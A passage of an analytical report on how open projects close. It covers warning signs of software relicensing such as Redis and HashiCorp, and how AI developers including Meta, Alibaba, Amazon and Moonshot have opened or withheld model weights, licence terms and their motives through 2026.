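The table lists the signs from earliest to latest. Only the first two have a counted false-alarm rate. A false alarm here is a project that showed the sign but had no closing event between January 2018 and May 2026.

| Warning sign | How early it appeared | How often it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One company controls the project | Usually from the start | 38 of 61 projects (62%) |
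| One company controls it and has venture capital | Often years before | 27 of 50 projects (54%) |
| Contributors give the owner broad rights | Often from the start | Not counted; common in foundation projects that stay open |
| The owner charges for the technology or restricts a related product | 5 to 14 years | Not counted; Kafka stayed open after Confluent restricted its tools |
| The company sells shares to the public | 1 to 2¼ years | Not counted |
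| Somebody publishes evidence of danger | Weeks to about a year | Not counted; journals kept publishing genetic summaries |
| The owner openly threatens to withdraw | Days to weeks | Not counted; NATS stayed open |

The early signs are the least precise guide to when a project will close. If 46% of venture-backed, single-company projects have a closing event within about 8.4 years, and the risk is constant, the annual risk is roughly 7%. A user who expected such a project to close in the next year would therefore be wrong about 13 times out of 14. For foundation projects without venture capital, the same calculation gives about 0.3% a year, though it rests on a single event in 40 projects. Both figures are slightly too low because some projects started after 2018 and had less time to close.

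Foster considers contributor agreements probably the biggest warning sign of a closure (*What Can Your OSPO Do About Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls* (2025)). An agreement is more worrying when it gives the rights to a company. Most Apache Software Foundation projects also require one, but the foundation receives the rights. A closure can also happen without this warning sign, as apparently happened with Redis.

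Redis users had the longest warning, which came from a restriction on a related product. In 2018 the company changed the licence for its modules to forbid competing commercial use, according to openpath.quest's *Relicensing and Rug Pulls*. It restricted the core program about six years later. AT&T's commercial prices and IBM's separate software charges were similar signs, because they showed that each owner had begun to treat the shared technology as a product to sell.

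Based on RedMonk's dates, MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp relicensed 12, 27 and 20 months after going public, respectively. But Confluent restricted its tools two and a half years before it went public, and Redis was still privately owned when it relicensed. A public offering may increase the pressure to earn more, but private investors can apply the same pressure without any announcement.

Financial trouble might be a better warning sign if outsiders could see it. Dmitrenko suggests that relicensing tends to follow commercial strain, and says CockroachDB and ScyllaDB spent several quarters changing their business strategies before they changed their licences. But companies change strategy for many reasons, and nobody has counted how often they do so without then changing their licences.

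A company's reputation gives limited reassurance. HashiCorp praised open source in the prospectus for its 2021 share sale but abandoned its open licence less than two years later. Foster points out that a company can change direction without notice, go out of business or be bought, after which its past conduct means little.

### What made closures hold or fail

Of the eleven cases that are at least five years old, seven closures were still holding at the five-year mark, two had weakened or partly reversed, and two had failed. At least four of the seven later failed in whole or in part: Berkeley published a nearly complete free Unix, a spy took the centrifuge designs, doctors pooled Myriad's reports, and NIH reopened its summary data. A closure that has held for five years may therefore not be permanent.

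The effectiveness of a closure depended a great deal on how hard it was to build a substitute and whether anyone had already started. Redis's outside programmers already knew the code and announced Valkey within eight days, whereas Minix was released eight years after AT&T limited the teaching of Unix. Public laboratories were already sequencing the genes that Celera controlled, but nobody else had records like Myriad's. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium likewise made nuclear secrecy more effective.

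Software owners can sometimes keep their users without a legal barrier. No popular fork emerged after MongoDB and Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, changed their licenses. Foster has not studied why. Her rough measure of use on GitHub also suggests that the forks of Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis are still used less than the originals.

Fontana thinks forking is now too expensive in most cases. *Begun, the Fork War Has* endorses a similar argument by Gabriel Anhaia, who expects the side with more money to wear the other down in court. They may be right about small projects, but companies paid for the work on OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey, and all three were still active in 2025.

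A fork can also discourage other owners from closing. Foster said that at least one company had abandoned a planned relicensing after seeing OpenTofu and Valkey succeed. Users can sometimes reverse a closure by protesting, without a fork. In 2019 the maintainer of Caddy, a web server, tried to require commercial licences for official ready-to-run copies, but gave up within months when users objected. The protest worked partly because the maintainer was willing to listen; HashiCorp ignored a much larger one.

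### Limits of the comparison

Fifteen cases are too few to measure the separate effects of six conditions. Even if each condition were either present or absent, they could combine in 64 ways, and most combinations would have no example. The cases also influenced one another. Elastic and Redis both adopted the licence that MongoDB had written, and NIH could exclude Chinese institutions in 2025 partly because it already required researchers to apply for its data.

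Most of these cases are well known because somebody objected, so quiet closures are probably missing, as are plans that companies dropped before anyone heard of them. Dmitrenko's larger sample only reduces this problem for software. The lists he drew on tend to leave out projects that people quietly abandoned, which probably makes volunteer and foundation projects look more stable than they are. His sample also includes no closures of scientific data and none by governments.

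Hindsight most affected the choice of warning signs. The restriction of the Redis modules counts as an early sign because the company later closed the core program. But a careful user in 2018 could reasonably have concluded that the restriction would help the company keep its promise about the core.

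## What have the leading AI developers opened and closed since 2019?

AI developers can close their technology at any launch by withholding the new model's weights. Since 2019, developers have moved both toward and away from open weights. Meta published the weights of its best models for almost three years and then stopped. Amazon kept its flagship models closed until December 2026, when it published the weights of a new one.

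### Flagships, year by year

The table shows whether the public could download the weights of each developer's flagship model at the end of each year. A dash means the developer did not yet offer a comparable model.

| Developer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (early December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No (GPT-3.5) | No (GPT-4) | No (o1) | No (GPT-5.2) | No (GPT-6) |
| Anthropic | – | No (Claude 2) | No (Claude 3.5) | No (Claude Opus 4.5) | No (Claude Fable 5.2) |
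| Google | No (LaMDA) | No (Gemini Pro) | No (Gemini 2.0) | No (Gemini 3) | No (Gemini 4) |
| xAI | – | No (Grok-1) | No (Grok-2) | No (Grok 4.1) | No (Grok) |
| Meta | Researchers only (OPT-175B) | **Yes** (Llama 2) | **Yes** (Llama 3.1) | **Yes** (Llama 4) | No (Muse Wonder) |
| Amazon | – | No (Titan) | No (Nova) | No (Nova 2) | **Yes** (Ergo) |
| Mistral | – | No (Mistral Medium) | **Yes**, for research (Large 2) | **Yes** (Large 3) | **Yes** (Large 4) |
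| Alibaba | – | No (Qianwen 2.0) | No (Qwen-Max) | No (Qwen3-Max) | No (Qwen4-Max) |
| DeepSeek | – | **Yes** (67B) | **Yes** (V3) | **Yes** (V3.2) | **Yes** (V4 series) |
| Moonshot | – | No (Kimi) | No (Kimi) | **Yes** (Kimi K2) | **Yes** (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Z.ai | On request (GLM-130B) | No (ChatGLM) | No (GLM-4-Plus) | **Yes** (GLM-4.7) | **Yes** (GLM-5.3) |

Two of the eleven developers had an open-weight flagship at the end of 2023, three at the end of 2024 and five at the end of 2025. Moonshot and Z.ai, both based in Beijing, account for the rise in 2025. The total is still five in December 2026, but Amazon has replaced Meta.

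Most of the last column follows Amazon (2026), which sorted its rivals' current models into open and closed weights when it announced Ergo. That comparison leaves out xAI. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert ranks xAI among the frontier developers, but in October he called a Meta model the strongest American open model by some margin (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026)), so xAI had very likely not published the weights of its best model by then.

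Annual snapshots miss changes that last less than a year. Alibaba's row reads "No" throughout, although Alibaba published its flagship's weights in August 2026 and kept the next flagship closed in November.

Counting models instead of developers gives a similar split. In September 2026, RedMonk was tracking 96 models, of which 51% were open in some form. That count treats a small model that runs on a laptop the same as a flagship.

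### OpenAI and the other closed flagships

OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in June 2018. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce spam and other harmful text. It released the other three in stages, the last in November. GPT-3 followed in 2020, and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's service.

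OpenAI later published the weights of some specialised systems, such as the speech recogniser Whisper in 2022. It did not publish another general language model until August 2025, when it released two gpt-oss models under the Apache licence. Two days later it launched GPT-5 and kept the weights private, so it had added an open product line while its flagship stayed closed. RedMonk overstates this change when it uses OpenAI as its main example of a developer that has changed direction, from the open GPT-2 to the closed GPT-3 to the open gpt-oss.

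Google has likewise sold access to its Gemini models since 2023 and published the smaller Gemma models since 2024. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model.

xAI has published old flagships. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after launch, and those of Grok-2 in August 2025, a year after launch. By then it was selling Grok 4. This gives outsiders something to study and build on, but it means that they always receive a model its developer no longer depends on.

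### Meta: from Llama to Muse

Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. That July it let almost anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially. It did the same with Llama 3 and 3.1 in 2024 and with two Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta also announced a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, whose weights it never released.

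A year later, on 8 April 2026, Meta announced its next flagship, Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model was proprietary, though chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the Muse family would later include new open models. According to RedMonk, Meta described Muse Spark as "not suitable for open sourcing". The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, was also closed. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta launched it with its first paid API.

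Outsiders had some warning. Behemoth never appeared, and in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Shortly before the launch, Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* relayed an Axios report that Meta was preparing both open and proprietary versions of its new models. The open versions might be smaller or lack part of the training, and Meta might keep advanced abilities such as writing code for the proprietary ones. Anyone who took Zuckerberg's remark seriously had about eight months' notice, which is short compared with most commercial closures in software.

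Llama's users kept the old models. Unlike the programmers who turned Redis into Valkey, however, they could not keep up by continuing development themselves. They could wait for Meta or switch to another developer's weights.

Meta partly reversed the closure within months. On 10 August it announced Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model with an Apache licence, which it had trained on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published an essay that day in favour of American open-source AI, and that Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

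Meta kept that promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each piece of text. Meta built it for programming and other long tasks, so the fear that the company would reserve coding ability for its closed models proved mostly wrong.

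Muse Spark Open was no longer Meta's best model when it was released. Meta had already moved on to Muse Spark 1.3, and three days earlier it had launched a larger model that customers can use only through Meta's own services (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Meta has therefore reopened a product line but not its best model, which leaves it closer to OpenAI's position than to its own in 2024.

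### Alibaba's Max models

Alibaba has published so many Qwen models that reporters often describe a closed one as a break with the company's past. Chang called three closed models that Alibaba launched in spring 2026 a notable departure. In November, Stan (2026) contrasted Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships" in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

Alibaba has offered both open and closed models almost from the start. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, traces the two lines back to the first generation, when the Qwen team distinguished its "large open-source model", Qwen-72B, from a large closed one. In 2024 and 2025 Alibaba offered Qwen-Max and then Qwen2.5-Max only through its own services, and it compared Qwen2.5-Max with the open Qwen2.5-72B. Its best open model sometimes overtook the latest Max. The open Qwen3 of April 2025, for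 example, was probably Alibaba's strongest model for several months. Stan's contrast therefore has some basis, but it leaves out most of the Max line.

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026 and promised to publish the weights the following week, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). It published them late on 12 August, the first time it had released a Max model's weights (凤凰网, *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重*, 2026).

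Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November with the same 2.4 trillion parameters, but Alibaba did not release its weights. The company's flagship had been downloadable for about three months. Alibaba had long withheld the weights of its Max models, and it returned to that practice after one exception while continuing to publish smaller models. One exception in about three years is little evidence of what it will do with the next Max.

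### Developers that publish their best models

DeepSeek has the longest unbroken record of open releases in the table, having published every flagship model since its first in late 2023. Its licence terms have become looser. It released V3 in December 2024 under its own licence, which listed forbidden uses, and released R1 a month later under the MIT licence.

Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) both became more open in July 2025. Moonshot, which had run its Kimi chatbot on closed models until then, published the weights of Kimi K2. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-4.5 after two years of selling access to its largest models and releasing only smaller ones.

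Mistral, a French company, has changed course most often. It became known in September 2023 for a small model that anyone could use for any purpose, but by December its best model was available only through its own service. In July 2024 it published Mistral Large 2 for research only, and in December 2025 it released Large 3 under the Apache licence. It announced Large 4 in October 2026. Lambert noted on 17 October that the weights were not yet out, but Amazon listed it as open on 1 December.

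Amazon's release of Ergo surprised people who follow the field, because the company had closed its lab for advanced AI in July and many assumed it had given up on large models. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports that the model has 1.1 trillion parameters. In Amazon's tests, Ergo led the other American open models on all seven coding benchmarks the company reported. Amazon calls Ergo "fully open-weights", which is accurate about the download but doesn't describe the licence.

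Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, publishes the weights of a family of models called Nemotron. It also releases much of the training data, though not all, according to Lambert (2026) in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, published its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and Inkling 2 Small in November.

### Licences with revenue limits

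Developers that publish large models have increasingly written their own licences. The table gives the main terms for several recent models. Its sources are Lambert's lecture and article, 华尔街见闻 for Qwen3.8-Max, and Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, for Ergo.

| Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| gpt-oss, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer, Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
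| Kimi K3 | Own | Separate agreement for hosting companies above a $20 million threshold; "Kimi K3" on screen above 100 million users or $20 million a month |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Own | Separate agreement for hosting and AI work-assistant companies above $50 million a year; model's name on screen above 100 million users or $20 million a month |
| GLM-5.3 | Own | Security review above a $10 billion threshold |
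| MiniMax M3 | Own | Separate agreement above $20 million a year; rules on use |
| Muse Spark Open | Own | Separate agreement above $20 million a month; "Built with Muse" on products; rules on use |
| Ergo | Own | Share of revenue; rules on use |

Alibaba's revenue limit of $50 million a year, or about $4.2 million a month, is roughly a fifth of Meta's. It counts the revenue of a company's whole group but applies to only two kinds of business. In Lambert's article, Meta's limit covers any company above it that uses the model in its products, but in his lecture it covers only companies that run the model for other people.

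These terms are aimed largely at hosting companies, the same rivals that MongoDB and Redis complained about. AI developers usually ask hosts to pay, whereas MongoDB's licence required them to publish their source code. Smaller companies can normally use any of these models without paying.

Several developers have set tighter licence terms for newer versions of their models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026, then GLM-5.3 under its own licence in August. Moonshot based Kimi K2's licence on the MIT licence but wrote more restrictive terms for K3. Alibaba released most of the Qwen3 models under the Apache licence but used its own licence for Qwen3.8-Max.

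Other developers have loosened their licences. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma let the company restrict a user's access remotely, but it released Gemma 4 under the Apache licence. The Linux Foundation has also written a permissive licence, OpenMDW, that covers weights, data and code together, and nineteen Nvidia models use it. In August 2026 the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve OpenMDW, and the discussion soon passed 90 messages without agreement.

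In all three cases where developers tightened their licences, the stricter licence covers a flagship model. Permissive licences mostly cover small models or older versions, with DeepSeek the main exception.

It is less clear how much the strict terms restrict anyone in practice. Lambert says almost nobody has complied with the requirement to display a model's name, and he expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. No court has tested most of these conditions. The terms probably matter most to large hosting companies, which developers can easily identify and have a financial reason to pursue. Muse Spark Open's terms also cover text that the model produces, so a developer cannot be sure whether they allow training another model on that text.

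### Waiting for the weights

A developer that launches a model before publishing its weights is the only seller of that model until the weights are out. RedMonk estimates that this gap is usually 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American ones. Individual Chinese releases mostly fit that estimate, but the gaps for American models vary widely.

| Model | Announced | Weights published | Delay |
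|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 18 July 2023 | None |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 18 April 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 96 days |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | About a year |
| Kimi K3 | 17 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 10 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 9 days |
| Muse Spark Open | 10 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 66 days |
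| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |
| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | None |

The choice of starting date can change the result greatly. Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 10 August, but it had announced the first, closed Muse Spark 190 days before it published any version of that size. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July, about two weeks before the launch in the table.

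A ten-day delay matters little to outsiders, and it may not earn the developer much either. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. After a year's delay, by contrast, outsiders get a model that its developer has already replaced. RedMonk thinks delays are getting longer overall and suggests watching whether the Chinese ones do too. The Chinese releases in the table show no sign of this so far, and Ergo shows that an American company can publish immediately when it wants to.

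### Smaller models and missing features

Until autumn 2026, American developers mostly published small models, while Chinese developers mostly published large ones. RedMonk put the typical Chinese release at 70 billion parameters or more and contrasted it with gpt-oss, Gemma, Muse Glimmer and IBM's Granite, which are easier to run locally. Muse Spark Open and Ergo have since weakened this pattern, although both are still much smaller than the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

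Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. That is plausible, since its 816 billion parameters take up about 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Qwen3.8-Max needs at least two servers full of Nvidia's most powerful chips, or one if the user compresses the weights to about half a byte each. Most people who use models this large will rent them from a host, and the licences with revenue limits apply mainly to hosts.

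A developer can also publish its main model but withhold some features and components. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max handles only text and always reasons at length before answering. Alibaba's paid version also accepts images, can answer immediately, handles about four times as much text by default and includes built-in tools. MiniMax similarly published its main H3 video model, but the parts that interpret source material and produce high-resolution output run only on its own servers.

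华尔街见闻 describes this division as common among open models. Redis and other software companies similarly gave away a core program and sold the advanced features. Users who compare only the names can easily miss the division, because Alibaba sells the fuller version as Qwen3.8-Max and publishes the other under a long technical name.

### Removing dangerous abilities

Moonshot cut material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the cut and 33% for its predecessor.

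Moonshot's release gave outsiders 48 percentage points more hacking ability than they already had, though 9.5 points less than Moonshot could have released. A developer can therefore restrict one ability and still publish a model that is much better at it than the last one. Security researchers who wanted the full version have a reason to complain, but the restriction did little to keep hacking skills from the public.

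Meta instead gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, because a downloaded copy runs without the filters that Meta puts around its own service. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by about one point compared with Muse Spark 1.2. Users can usually undo such training more easily than filtering.

Developers sometimes remove abilities from closed models too. When Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max, it removed data meant to improve attacking skills but kept data on finding and repairing flaws, and then did not publish the weights. Removing an ability therefore doesn't show that a developer is preparing an open release.

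### Less published research

In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's size, architecture and mix of training text. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld all three, citing competition and safety. Google similarly described the size, data and hardware of PaLM in 2022, but gave no size for the larger Gemini models in 2023.

Withholding the details of how a model was trained is a separate kind of closing, because it affects people who want to build a model as well as those who want to use one. A researcher who could not afford to train GPT-3 could still learn from the paper how OpenAI had trained it.

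Some developers that publish weights now also disclose less about their models. In 2022, Meta released a daily logbook of problems from training OPT-175B, but for Llama 4 it issued a blog post and a short description of the model. Alibaba wrote technical papers on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max without a systematic explanation of how it had trained the model.

Moonshot, by contrast, published a technical report and key parts of its training software together with Kimi K3's weights, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). DeepSeek also wrote a technical report on V4. A few non-profit groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its Olmo models, still release data, code and weights together. The decline is clear at OpenAI and Google, partial at Meta and Alibaba, and hard to see at the Chinese start-ups.

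Publishing weights limits how much a developer can hide. Anyone can see from the files Alibaba released that Qwen3.8-Max has 92 layers and 512 specialised sub-networks, of which it uses 11 at a time. 华尔街见闻 compared this design with Kimi K3's and concluded that the two had become very similar. The files do not reveal what data Alibaba used or how it trained the model to carry out long tasks, which are the details a competitor would most want.

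## Why do AI developers publish weights, and what would make them stop?

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets other companies sell the same model, so it usually expects to gain in some other way. It may sell products that people use with the model, want to weaken a competitor, or lack enough computers to serve every customer itself. It may also want outside help or believe that AI should be open, but any of these reasons can stop applying.

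### Selling chips, cloud services and advice

Nvidia earns money when people run AI models on its chips, whoever made the models. The newsletter A Letter a Day reports that Nvidia is investing $26 billion in open-weight research, and interprets this as a way to protect chip sales, since customers who pay a closed lab's high prices have less left to spend on computing. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) suggests that Nvidia also benefits because, if many companies train and run models, none may grow large enough to design its own chips. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, whose parent company designs its own chips. Both explanations are outsiders' inferences, though they fit Nvidia's business well.

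Nvidia would have less reason to pay for free models if the companies running them bought their chips elsewhere. A change of leadership matters less, because Nvidia will want to sell chips whoever runs it. Nvidia has confirmed that Jensen Huang, who publicly defended open models in July, resigned as chief executive and left the board. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, dates the resignation to 12 November and reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, stepped in while the board looks for a successor.

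Other companies sell services related to their models. RedMonk explains that IBM can recover the cost of its Granite models through consulting and software, and that Alibaba develops models partly to bring customers to its cloud. This works only if people who download the model also buy the services. Alibaba's recent licence requires large hosting companies to make a separate agreement, which suggests Alibaba worries about customers running Qwen on another cloud.

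### Undercutting rivals

The complement argument applies to Meta, which said in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model" (quoted in Jamison and Yu, 2026, *Competing for the Future of AI*). Meta made most of its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving Llama away, and a good free model made it harder for other companies to charge high prices for theirs.

This reason has weakened now that Meta sells access to its Muse models. Patience (2026) observes in *Edition 15* that neither Meta's paid model nor its free one earns the company anything directly. He expects the free one, Muse Spark Open, to be good enough for many of the customers Meta needs for the paid one. Meta could reduce this conflict by publishing its models later or making the free ones less capable. If Chinese developers keep supplying cheap models, Meta's rivals will face price competition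 whether or not Meta spends money on free models.

Patience argues that open-weight models can limit what closed labs charge without winning many customers. Older evidence suggests that closed labs could still charge much more. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes a study of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the text but took nearly 96% of the revenue. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (pieces of text roughly a word long), while open models averaged 23 cents.

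Customers have since become more willing to switch. On a service run by software company Databricks, open-weight models' share of use rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). But Nathan Lambert thinks people who rely on AI to write code will always pay extra for the best model. In a June essay on his site, Interconnects, he said he would pay $2,000 a month for the tools he already uses.

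### Using other companies' computers

A developer with too few chips can publish its weights and let hosting companies serve the customers it would otherwise turn away. Moonshot is the most likely example, because it ran out of capacity for new subscribers in July 2026, a week before it published Kimi K3's weights. Moonshot may also earn money when large hosts run its models, since it has separate agreements with them.

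The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. Moonshot had published Kimi K2's weights a year earlier, so the July shortage can't fully explain its openness. If the motive is real, it should weaken when Moonshot gets enough chips, because the hosts would then be taking customers Moonshot could serve itself.

A shortage of computing power can have the opposite effect on a closed developer. Lambert expects leading labs to delay offering their best models to outside programmers, partly to save computing power for more profitable uses.

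### Attracting developers and staff

Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models. Willison quotes the company as saying that its first open-weight model, Inkling, is "not the strongest overall model available today". The company recommends Inkling as a base for customisation and lists its availability on Tinker as an advantage. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is focusing on customisation for now. Thinking Machines would have less reason to publish weights if customers fine-tuned Inkling on competitors' services, or if a later model were good enough to sell on its own.

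Outsiders who adapt a model may also help its developer build the next one, by finding faults and publishing useful training data and methods. Jamison and Yu, of the University of Florida, tried to measure this with data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, from July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 and counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on it each month. They estimated that

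**effect of openness on adoption = 6.453 − 14.923 × quality**

Here quality is a score from a set of benchmark tests, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect is on the logarithm of adoption relative to the alternatives. For a model of median quality (0.169), raising openness by 0.1 increases relative adoption by about 48%. The effect is zero at a quality of 0.43, and for the best model in the sample (0.575) the same change reduces relative adoption by about 19%. This may be because the best models are too large for most people to run and adapt themselves.

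They also found that an extra hundred outside developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of the next model. That would be a large gain for a typical model, but the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is barely distinguishable from chance.

Jamison and Yu conclude that the immediate benefits of openness are less than half its immediate costs, so developers must expect later gains. This conclusion depends heavily on their method. They set the costs at levels that would explain what companies had done, then divided the implied benefits between the present and the future. Conviction or a government subsidy could therefore look like an expected future gain. They also assume, plausibly, that openness becomes much more expensive as a model approaches the best available, so the paper isn't evidence for that claim.

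Openness may help with hiring too, though companies have said little about this. Lambert, who helped build the fully open Olmo models, lists "a differentiated career path" among his reasons for doing such work. Researchers can show published weights to future employers. This can help companies recruit only while researchers have a choice of jobs and care about publishing.

### Conviction

Thinking Machines also gives reasons of principle. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it calls safe open-weight models "public goods" and argues that people should be able to shape the AI they use because they know their own work best. It also warns that without strong open models, a few labs would hold most of the expertise.

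The company gave up little by acting on this belief, since Inkling was not among the best models and helps to sell Tinker. Its commitment will face a harder test when it has a model that customers would pay a great deal to use. Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly and at length for open AI in 2024, but Meta closed its flagship model two years later. Investors can also overrule leaders who favor openness, and a founder who favors it can leave.

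### Amazon's change of mind

In December 2025 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts that open-weight models were expensive to make and had no obvious way to pay for themselves. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," he said, according to RedMonk. theCUBE Research's *Matt Garman’s AMA Reveals Insights Missing from his re:Invent 2025 Keynote* reports that he thought somebody would eventually have to charge, and that Amazon would not subsidise models indefinitely unless it could offer customers something distinctive.

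A year later Amazon published the weights of Ergo. It cited customer demand and said open weights put customers "in control of their AI". Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on AI models and chips, told the company's annual conference that customers wanted "a competitive open model from a partner they trust". According to Millward, he said they had asked for an American model because they were concerned about security, regulation and continuity of supply. Technology reporters quoted by Slashdot say companies also want to keep their prompts and data private.

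Customers may well have said all this, but that doesn't explain how Amazon makes its money back, which is probably through its cloud business. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, reports that Amazon already hosted more than 100 open-weight models from other developers. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens for Ergo and $3 per million output tokens. On Amazon's own Trainium3 chips, Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second, or 2,200 with a second chip designed for the purpose. Anyone can download Ergo, but few can run it that fast, and this speed may be the distinctive offer that Garman wanted.

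Amazon also gave up less revenue by releasing Ergo's weights than it would have by releasing a leading model's. In Amazon's own test of software engineering, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of every other open model tested but well behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (85.3) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (80.8). Amazon also sells access to Claude and GPT models, so customers who want a better model can still buy it from Amazon.

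It is unclear how much Amazon protected itself against other hosts. Gillin says companies may modify and redistribute Ergo without paying licensing fees, but Lambert has described a licence that claims a share of revenue.

Garman's remark therefore did not predict well what Amazon would do. His argument may still hold for a model that cost billions and could compete with the best closed ones. Amazon would have to decide whether to keep publishing Ergo's weights if a later version caught up with Claude, or if other clouds learned to run Ergo as cheaply as Amazon does.

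### Who pays for training?

Garman's argument combines the decision to train a model with the decision to publish its weights. The cost of training should affect only the first, because the company has already spent the money by the time it makes the second. Suppose a company could earn $900 million by selling a model privately, or $1.1 billion by publishing it and selling cloud services around it. Publishing is better whether the model cost $300 million or $1 billion. If the company expects training to cost $2 billion, it shouldn't train the model.

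Rising costs can still lead to closure indirectly. Models that cost more to train are usually better, so customers will pay more for them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a common index in September, at 60% of the price. A start-up with a model that good may also need cash long before it benefits from outside developers.

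Lambert expects costs to change what open developers build. He thinks they may eventually lack the revenue to keep up with the leading labs, and will then focus on cheaper models for specific business tasks. If so, developers could keep publishing weights while the best open models fell further behind.

RedMonk says the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also get state support, through programmes that include an $8 billion investment fund. Artzi cautions that outsiders can't tell how much these companies depend on this support. If they depend on it heavily, a change in government policy could end open releases that looked like commercial decisions.

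Companies could also share the cost through a consortium. Suppose ten companies would each save $150 million by using an open model that costs $1 billion to train. None would pay for it alone, but if all ten joined, each would pay $100 million and save $50 million on net. Each would save even more by letting the others pay, since anyone can download the result. The plan still works if three drop out, because the other seven would pay about $143 million each. If a fourth leaves, each share rises to about $167 million, which is more than the model saves each company, so the rest should leave too.

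Companies that contribute to Linux face the same temptation, but Linux can survive it more easily because companies lend it programmers a few at a time, whereas a training run needs a great deal of money for hardware and electricity at once. As Artzi points out, volunteers can contribute their own labour but not a data centre. Public money would avoid the problem of companies dropping out. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) summarises his ATOM Project as a case for American investment in open models in response to competition from China.

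### Do cheap models create enough demand?

Supporters of open models reply that cheap AI increases demand for everything people use with it. Lambert predicts that the companies around open models will together be worth far more than OpenAI and Anthropic. According to his reading list, *Some Simple Economics of Open versus Closed AI* (August 2026), by the economist Christian Catalini, similarly argues that open models will gain value as a complement to large parts of the existing economy. Catalini and James Bessen, who co-authored the model of sharing among weavers and steelmakers, both signed Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, which predicts large economic benefits at very low cost.

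Open models may benefit the economy without giving developers an incentive to publish weights. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who did the OpenRouter study, estimate that better use of open models could save customers about $25 billion a year, before switching costs. But most of those savings would be lost revenue for companies that sell models.

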